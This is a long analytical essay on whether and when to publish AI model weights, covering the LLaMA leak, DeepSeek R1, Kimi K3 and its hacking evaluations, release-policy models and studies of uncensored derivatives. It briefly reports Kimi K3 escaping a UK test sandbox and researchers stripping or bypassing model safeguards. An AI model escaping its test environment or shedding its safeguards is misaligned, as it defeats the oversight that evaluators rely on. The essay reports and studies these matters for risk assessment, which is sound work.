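On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a limited release of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then too many people had the weights to stop them spreading.

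Each successful applicant received complete weights, just as each participant did in the Covenant run. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests. If it had approved only a thousand, and a leak had a value of −3, the formula would still give a 74% chance that at least one recipient would wrongly favour publishing. Hosted access would have let researchers study the model's answers without giving each of them the power to release it, although they could not have examined its internal workings as closely.

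Nobody has publicly established who leaked the weights or why. The person may have thought a leak would benefit everyone, or may not have cared. Either way, the leaker overruled Meta's decision about who should have the model. Within two weeks, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. That July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use it commercially. The enthusiasm after the leak may have influenced Meta's decision to allow commercial use, though Meta could have planned to do so anyway.

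In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Meta that people could use the leaked model for fraud, malware and harassment. No one has convincingly traced a large wave of such crime to it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, although Meta had forbidden military use. The report did not show that the tool had harmed anyone or that the researchers had relied on the leak.

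### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1 model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question. OpenAI had introduced a model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, but kept its weights, training method and full reasoning text private, partly to protect its lead. Google offered a similar model through its own services. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Alibaba had already published an experimental open model of this kind, but R1 was the first open model to roughly match o1 in mathematics and programming.

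DeepSeek also explained how it had trained R1. It rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, and the model learned to reason at greater length. Other developers could copy this method without using R1's weights, so publishing it was a release in itself and just as hard to take back.

In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his reasons for publishing. He thought keeping a model closed gave a company only a temporary advantage, whereas publishing earned respect and attracted talented staff. These reasons are strategic, and they don't depend on believing the danger was lower than OpenAI estimated.

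The release did put pressure on OpenAI. Eleven days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before publishing them, it had tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking through fine-tuning, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

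By then R1 was far from the most dangerous model available. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2025), compared several models on Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions. R1, the model that had put OpenAI under pressure, solved 16.7% of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss, published after much more testing, solved 49.5%, and the closed GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI's figures also imply that people downloaded gpt-oss at least twice as often as R1 in the month after each release.

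DeepSeek's R1 had weak safeguards. Dario Amodei said in February 2025 that it had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding information about biological weapons, though he did not think such models were literally dangerous yet. If he was right, publishing R1 was a tolerable decision, but DeepSeek took too little care over it. R1's success could still encourage other developers to take as little care with a dangerous model.

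### Kimi K3 and its tests

The Beijing company Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 through its own services on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall in the company's tests. In blind comparisons, software developers preferred K3 to all the leading American models for building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

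Anthropic and OpenAI could have published models at least this strong but kept them closed, partly out of concern about misuse and partly because they make money from hosted access. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the chief executives of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. He overlooks that they might also be worried about safety, but his point is a good reason not to treat their restraint as independent evidence of danger.

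Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to publish K3's weights. Demand for the model exceeded the company's computing capacity, and it stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days. American export controls have made advanced chips hard for Chinese companies to obtain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that once the weights are public, other companies can run the model in their own data centres, which spreads Moonshot's influence without using its chips. Moonshot can still sell access itself. The release also suited the Chinese government, since President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at an AI conference in Shanghai that month.

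Britain's AI Security Institute had intended to test K3 once the weights were public, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Instead, the institute and CAISI ran a limited set of tests together and published the results on 23 July, four days before the release date. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of hacking.

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each into a working attack, and earns partial credit for reaching milestones. The most serious result is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer. The second test simulates an attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

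| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | not reported | 6 and 7 for the top two |

GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used against OpenAI's agents earlier that month, was the best open-weight model at hacking before K3. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average ExploitBench score for the US models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 did not achieve full code execution.

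K3 was therefore a moderate advance on what people could already download, and well behind the best closed models. But the comparison probably understates how useful K3 would be to a criminal. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, whereas the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop or carry out attacks.

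K3's one complete network attack in ten attempts is also hard to interpret. If the true success rate is one in ten, somebody who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. An attempt that used the whole allowance of 100 million tokens would cost about $1,200 at K3's launch price of roughly $12 per million. But ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed first attempt might lead the owners to block the next one. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if it is directed to and given a way in.

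### What followed the K3 release

Moonshot then published the weights on Hugging Face, along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Moonshot had publicly committed to a release date before the institutes published any findings. Worse findings would have forced it to either break that commitment or release a model that two governments had just described as dangerous.

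The most notable problems researchers reported over the following months came from tests, not from attacks on victims. In August, K3 escaped a test environment at the UK institute but did not try to break into outside websites, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the security company Mindgard got K3 and an older Kimi model to discuss biological weapons, but did not establish whether the information would work. This is only modest reassurance, because victims of a cyberattack often can't tell which model the attacker used, if any.

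The clearest benefit has been wider access, since organisations with enough hardware no longer have to wait for Moonshot to have spare capacity. Hugging Face's defence in July came before K3 appeared, so it supports the case for open models in general more than the case for this release.

On this evidence, K3 is a case of commercial and national strategy. Moonshot may also have been right that the benefits exceeded the harm, though it is too early to be sure. The release allowed any organisation with enough hardware to have a model at K3's level, but the developers of the best US models still controlled whether the public would get those models' much stronger hacking abilities.

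The closed developers may also have contributed to K3 through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of this, but that is only a suspicion. If it is correct, some of K3's ability came from the models of companies that kept their weights private but sold access to the public. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a model trained this way can gain advanced abilities without the original's safeguards. A developer that offers hosted access may therefore be giving others some of the abilities it meant to withhold.

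### Moonshot limits its next model

In October Moonshot announced a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, and this time said it had tried to limit the danger by removing data about hacking from the training material while keeping general programming skills. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports Moonshot's figures of 81.0% for K3.1 Pro on its internal hacking test and 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. K3.1 Pro still did better than K3, and nobody independent had verified the results. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware, so Moonshot may have been responding to its government as well as to its own concerns.

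Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, the same week that the French company Mistral published Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Few people can run K3.1 Pro at home. Even compressed, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, according to a table in the same article that apparently came from Moonshot. That is close to the average that the best US models had reached in July, though the test conditions may have differed from the institutes'. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* also puts the model only a few points behind one of Anthropic's strongest models on an important hacking benchmark. Removing the data seems to have slowed the model's progress in hacking without stopping it. Moonshot's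 caution did not bind its rivals either. A recent model from DeepSeek, which usually publishes its weights, scored 85.7% on what appears to be the same internal test.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The strongest model anywhere sets that frontier, even if it is closed. Each time OpenAI or Anthropic builds a better hacking model, Moonshot can therefore publish a better one too without breaking its rule, although it cannot monitor or block the people who download it. Moonshot's precautions also apply only to its own work. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. Anyone with enough hardware can start from the same K3 weights and add the hacking data that Moonshot left out.

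## If someone else will release anyway, does holding back still matter?

Moonshot's caution with K3.1 Pro did not bind its rivals, so a developer in its position can fairly ask what it achieves by holding back. If a comparable open model will appear soon anyway, the developer loses users and the public goes without a useful tool in the meantime, while criminals only have to wait. Gokaslan and Cohen argued along these lines when they published their copy of GPT-2.

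A developer should compare the world with its release to the world without it. Even if someone else will release a substitute, it may be weaker, arrive later, or be available to fewer people, and those differences can be important.

### How much one release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) offer a careful version of the argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. To assess it, an analyst first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then estimates how large the threat is without open models and how well society already defends against it. After that, the analyst asks what open models add and how easily new defences could deal with the addition. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the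 answer.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too. They considered the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people considerable. Photoshop users could already make such images, but someone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and then share the model with people who had no editing skills.

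The judgement about software flaws was reasonable in early 2024, but it is out of date now that Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network. It also depended on defenders keeping better access than attackers to the best tools, which is harder to guarantee if developers release those tools to everyone at the same time.

How much holding back matters depends heavily on what the open release is compared with. A closed model with the same test scores is only a partial substitute for open weights, because its operator can still intervene. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, since its safeguards can fail. The useful comparison is with what a particular attacker could actually get from the closed model.

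Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot settle a release decision by itself. It does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and it cannot make developers coordinate.

### When every developer points to the others

Coordination matters most when the baseline includes models that nobody has released yet. Suppose that five developers hold similar models. Publishing would bring each developer a benefit of 3, and the public would suffer a harm of 10 if any of them published. If a developer believes there is a probability q that somebody else will publish, its own release adds an expected harm of only 10(1 − q). Even a developer that counts all of this harm will then publish if

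3 > 10(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 70%. If all five believe that q is 80%, they all publish, and each can say afterwards that the others were going to do it. If they all believe that q is 20%, they all hold back, and that belief also turns out to be right. The models are equally dangerous in both cases, so the fact that everyone released does not show that restraint would have been futile.

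A credible promise to hold back can therefore do some good even if it binds only one developer, because it gives the others less reason to expect a release. The promise achieves much less if another developer is determined to publish regardless, because q is then 100% and restraint can change only the timing of the public release.

Developers can also raise risk substantially through a series of releases that each add little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, it grows to about 2.6 times its original level, even though each developer can truthfully say it added little. The report proposes setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk before measuring what each release adds.

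Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make the same point about successive releases. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They would judge a model by whether its dangers exceed what society can absorb at the time, but they also recommend only light checks for models well below the closed frontier. The limit based on what society can absorb is safer because the frontier keeps moving, and a model well below it in two years could be more dangerous than anything available today.

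### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months and 7 points.

The lag in hacking seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that usually require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the 32-step simulated attack that AISI later gave Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got as far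 as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations of this kind.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
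| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and is for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has widened again since July.

AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them. It also says its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. General tests may instead overestimate open models. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its wider abilities, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

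A lower price can partly make up for a lag in capability. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in each attempt, but an attacker could run about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Because of these lags, restraint by some developers delays public access to hacking abilities longer than restraint by others. A closed developer that keeps its best weights private delays public access to similar abilities by perhaps four to seven months. A developer of open models may delay it by only weeks, because another open model with similar abilities often follows soon after. GLM-5.2 led the open models at hacking in June 2026, K3 overtook it in July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The futility argument was therefore stronger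 for Z.ai than for Anthropic.

### Whom does restriction delay?

A particular person's wait for access can be shorter or longer than the average lag between models. A government might steal a withheld model's weights before anyone releases an equivalent, while a small hospital might be unable to run the equivalent once it appears. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically.

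Commey models capable adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and a scattered population of defenders. If a developer restricts its AI model, each group looks for an adequate substitute. They might build one, steal one, buy access through an intermediary, train a model on another's outputs, or wait for a rival's release. Commey combines these routes into one rate per group, λ (lambda), which gives an average wait of 1/λ years. In his illustrative baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years.

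Commey then adds up the time that each group can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to later years. If ρ (rho) is the yearly discount rate, the total for a group is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

With his discount rate of 0.35, restriction gives adversaries the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90. A group's access (A) always rises with the rate at which it finds substitutes (λ), so adversaries get more access than defenders under restriction exactly when they find substitutes faster. An immediate release would give each group 2.86 years, assuming both could use the model right away.

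In that situation, release closes the gap between the groups, but it also gives adversaries more access than they had before. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on what each group can do with the model. After t years, the expected capability that release has added for a group is

q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. In one of Commey's examples, λ is 2 per year for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, so after a year of restriction, adversaries have an 86% chance of having found a substitute and defenders only 39%. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it at that point helps defenders more. If it is five times as useful for attack, release adds 5 × 0.135, or about 0.68, for adversaries and 1 × 0.607, or about 0.61, for defenders, so adversaries gain more even though they find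 substitutes much faster.

Opportunistic criminals would not go to the trouble of stealing or training a model, but they would download one. They may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so they get nearly the full benefit of a release. Withholding a model may still be worthwhile because of these criminals, even if a hostile state already has an equivalent. Withholding it achieves nothing against that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

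Commey's model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which does not fit a rival's release well. When a rival publishes weights, both groups can download them on the same day. Unlike theft or secret development, the release itself gives adversaries no head start, though they may still set the model up faster, especially if it needs expensive hardware. Someone who argues that a rival will soon publish anyway therefore can't simply assume that restriction favours adversaries in the meantime.

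### Comparing four release policies

Commey next compares four policies. A developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders the model before releasing it, release it immediately with safeguards, or release it immediately with minimal restrictions. The comparison accounts for opportunistic misuse, the wider benefits of access, and irreversible losses. It assumes that capable adversaries can remove the safeguards but that some opportunists will not remove them.

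He tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread across ranges that he chose, and then repeated the exercise with wider ranges:

| Policy | Best in the main comparison | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

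These percentages count the combinations of assumptions in which each policy does best. They are not probabilities that a policy is right, because nobody knows which combination is closest to reality. Widening the ranges of the assumptions brings controlled access almost level with safeguarded release, although nothing about the world has changed. Within the main comparison, controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the highest quarter. Of the 642 combinations that favour a defender-first window, 118 do so by a negligible margin.

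The results show that each policy can be best under assumptions a reasonable person might hold. A developer who says "someone else will release it" is giving an opinion on only one input, and the other inputs can reverse the conclusion. Commey lists several that have not been measured, including how quickly defenders turn access into working protection and how many new attackers a public release would create.

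### What a head start can buy in cyber defence

A defender-first window helps only if defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, Commey gives the probability as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. In his baseline, defenders need about five months on average. A two-week window then succeeds only 9% of the time, a three-month window 42% and a six-month window 60%. No window, however long, succeeds more than 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries only three months, a full year's window would succeed 11% of the time.

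Z.ai said on 14 August that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and give selected security partners access first, because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. This was a welcome precedent, but two weeks is little time to fix that many flaws unless much of the work was already done.

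Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, try to calculate how long such a window should be. They model a race between one attacker and one defender over newly discovered software flaws. The attacker must find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and send out a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. The attacker can also study a finished patch to learn how to attack computers that don't have it yet. Each week, each side has a certain chance of completing its next step, and a better AI model raises that chance.

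Their estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, show why a head start can matter. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to prepare an attack on a given flaw, and the defender needs about 10 weeks to send out a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender is slightly faster on average, although either side can still finish first in a particular case. The better model speeds up the defender too, but when both sides have it, the attacker has fewer steps and is faster on average.

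In the full model, the best policy for Mythos Preview is to give it to defenders alone for 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, this reduces how often attacks occur by about a fifth. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of the models' abilities, giving defenders some early access remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

The figure of 168 days is much less certain than the general case for a head start. The weekly chances come from five simulated experts, all played by the same AI model, and the best length depends on an assumed penalty for delay. With one flaw at stake instead of two, the best length falls to 84 days. Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot get an equivalent model until the developer releases its own, which leaves out the futility argument. The lag of four to seven months that AISI reports suggests that a closed developer might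 have roughly 168 days before an open equivalent appeared, but a developer of open models with a close rival probably would not.

Project Glasswing provides some practical evidence too. Through it, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview before any public release. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla has professional security staff and can send updates to its users quickly. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of 63 days for organisations to fix known software flaws. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may not be among the selected partners.

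### What a delay can buy in biology

A delay of a few months probably gives less protection in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in 2025 that AI models already outperformed PhD-level experts at planning laboratory procedures and working out why experiments had failed. Doing well on such tests is still a long way from making a dangerous virus. But if someone did make one, defences could take years, as Amodei warned.

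Some useful measures take less time than developing a vaccine. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, and Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks among the ways to make society more resilient. A company could start checking within months, but getting every country to require checks would almost certainly take longer than the current lag between closed and open models.

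Delay also reduces risk even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If releasing a model would add a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, waiting six months avoids about half a percentage point of risk. But the danger in later years stays the same unless defences improve or the model becomes safer. Tse and colleagues regard removing hazardous material from the training data as one of the most durable protections for open weights, though users can still supply the missing information. Developers have to remove the material before they train the model, so a delay that begins after training comes too late to do this.

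## Do fine-tuned versions multiply the decisions?

A developer decides once whether to publish a model's weights. After that, anyone with a copy can decide whether to adapt the model to a new task, merge it with another model, weaken its safeguards, add an ability or publish the result. Most of these choices affect hardly anyone else, but a few could affect everyone, and the original developer has no say in them.

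### Family trees of models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to trace which were derived from which. One of their trees begins with a language model from IBM's Granite 3.1 series. That model had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, but the tree grew to 146 derivative models over five generations. A few other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

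Most derivatives are only a few steps removed from the original model. Laufer and colleagues' figures imply that about a fifth of fine-tuned models started from another fine-tuned model. They could count only the links between models that people had recorded, so the real family trees are probably larger.

People who modify a derivative often know less about the model they start from than people who modify the original do. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's documentation is about twice as long as its derivatives' documentation, and that software wrote part of the documentation for about 30% of derivatives. Someone modifying a model several generations down may not know what data an earlier modifier used or whether anyone tested the safeguards afterwards.

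Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives, although nobody agrees on how many. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the name Qwen. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448 and says that people had added 180 to 210 a day that year. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). A further table from Hugging Face divides 134,553 of them by type:

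| Type of Qwen derivative | What it is | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that users add to the original | 94,320 |
| Fine-tuned model | A full model with further training | 28,908 |
| Compressed copy | The same model in a smaller file | 9,564 |
| Other | | 1,761 |

Most of these models have few users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that more than half of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads each and together made up only 2.4% of all downloads. But some derivatives reach more people than the originals. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one community account that publishes compressed copies received 16.4% of downloads, while DeepSeek's own account received 9.6%.

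The original models come from far fewer developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) estimates that the share of new derivatives built on Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, excluding compressed copies and models with five or fewer downloads. Thousands of people make the later decisions, but most of them work with models that one company chose to release.

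### Versions without safeguards

People can remove the safeguards from open weights cheaply and with little expertise, and many publish the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 12,360 Hugging Face pages connected with this practice between January 2024 and early March 2026. They consist of 3,471 original models with weakened or missing safeguards, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets. At least 1,055 people or groups made the original models, and 61% of them published only one.

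People published about 89 of these originals a month until November 2025, when new software made them easier to produce, and about 338 a month afterwards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports an earlier count of 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models, or less than 2%. The two counts use different definitions and methods, so they don't show how much the total has changed.

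These numbers are weak evidence about harm, because someone might remove safeguards to write violent fiction, to study how models fail or to commit fraud. 10a Labs also examined 1,643 programs that used such models. An AI model classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, but nobody measured its accuracy. Many of the models are also small (41% of the entries have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters), and removing a weak model's refusals does not give it the knowledge to design a pandemic virus.

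Once somebody has published an unrestricted version of a model, a second one adds little risk, so the 3,471 models should not be counted as 3,471 separate chances of catastrophe. The most important case is the first unrestricted version of a model with a dangerous ability that other open models lack.

### Two rounds of the same problem

The formula for the unilateralist's curse applies first to the developers who could release a model and then to the people who could modify it. A sensible developer would work backwards, starting with what others might do after the release. The value of the release is then

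V = B − H × (1 − (1 − m)^M)

B is the value of the release if nobody makes a harmful modification, including the benefit of all the useful derivatives. H is the extra harm from a particular harmful modification. M is the number of people who might make that modification, and m is the chance that any given person among them does. The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one of them does.

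Suppose B is 1, H is 3, and 1,000 well-meaning people consider the modification. Each judges its value with an independent error of the standard size, so the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 74%, as for any step worth −3. The release is therefore worth 1 − 3 × 0.74, or about −1.2, although it looks beneficial to anyone who considers only the original model.

Now suppose that five developers could release this model. The results depend on whether they count the later modification and on how many of them must agree:

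| | Any one can release; all ignore the modification | Any one can release; all count it | Three of five must agree; all count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value they are trying to judge | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Chance of release | over 99.9% | 44% | about 1% |
| Chance that the harmful modification follows | 74% | 33% | about 1% |

Counting the modification more than halves the danger, and a vote nearly eliminates it. But a vote is practical only in the first round, when the five developers can meet. After a release, 1,000 scattered strangers can't meet, and nobody has a list of who they are.

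Some people will do harm on purpose, which the example leaves out. If one of the 1,000 modifiers is sure to make the modification for that reason, the chance that someone makes it rises to 100% and the release is worth −2. Teaching the other 999 to judge more carefully would then not lower that chance.

H covers only the marginal risk, so it may be close to zero if a similar model with the same dangerous ability is already available. Holding back would then mostly deprive the public of the benefits in B. Those benefits can be large, because someone is more likely to have a good idea when many people modify the model. If only one outside developer in a hundred would think of a particular useful adaptation, 1,000 of them would almost certainly produce it. The company that trained the model might never have thought of it. ControlNet, the Stanford researchers' tool for guiding Stable Diffusion's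 pictures, is one such adaptation.

Some people who modify models also weaken their safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research showing that ordinary fine-tuning can do this, and that standard tests often fail to detect the change. Somebody who fine-tunes a model to write legal documents may therefore take a harmful step without considering it, so it is hard to assume that only people who want an unrestricted model will produce one. But the accidental versions probably add little danger because deliberate ones are so easy to find.

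### OpenAI tests the worst case

A developer can privately make the harmful modification itself and measure the result. If releasing the model would still be worthwhile with that modification in circulation, the developer does not need to guess how many people would make it.

OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues describe training the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and hacking. They had it practise tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web search, and exercises from hacking competitions. They then compared it with other open and closed models.

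The modified versions of gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. The biology version was slightly more capable than existing open models, but Wallace and colleagues judged that the advance was not substantial. OpenAI had postponed the release in July for further safety tests, and then went ahead with it.

The test was demanding because few outsiders have OpenAI's skill at training models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month, so a mistake would have been very hard to contain. But the test covered only two kinds of danger and the training methods of 2025. Someone could later combine the same weights with better tools or a better method.

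Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared its model with others already available, a standard that shifts as new models are released. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method, but the company alone decided what level of danger was acceptable. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Hundreds of gpt-oss versions without safeguards also appeared, as OpenAI should have expected. They would be evidence against its decision only if they were more dangerous than the versions it had tested.

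### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to make the harmful modification harder. A model learns to refuse late in training, and further training can reverse this. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, anyone modifying it would have to teach it that skill.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtered models substantially resisted learning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models could withstand with safeguards added after the main training. The filtered models did just as well on unrelated subjects as the unfiltered ones.

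Filtering also required little computing, less than 1% of what it took to train the model, although it removed many harmless documents. Its main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The study also measured knowledge about biological threats, not whether anyone could make a weapon. By the usual estimate, the largest attack took only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 chip can perform in less than a day. We can therefore conclude little about a well-funded group that is willing to spend much more on computing.

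Results from other models are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, though developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to say why. They conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend software. That may be why K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot removed data on the subject. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* study, so their account of filtering's failures is especially credible.

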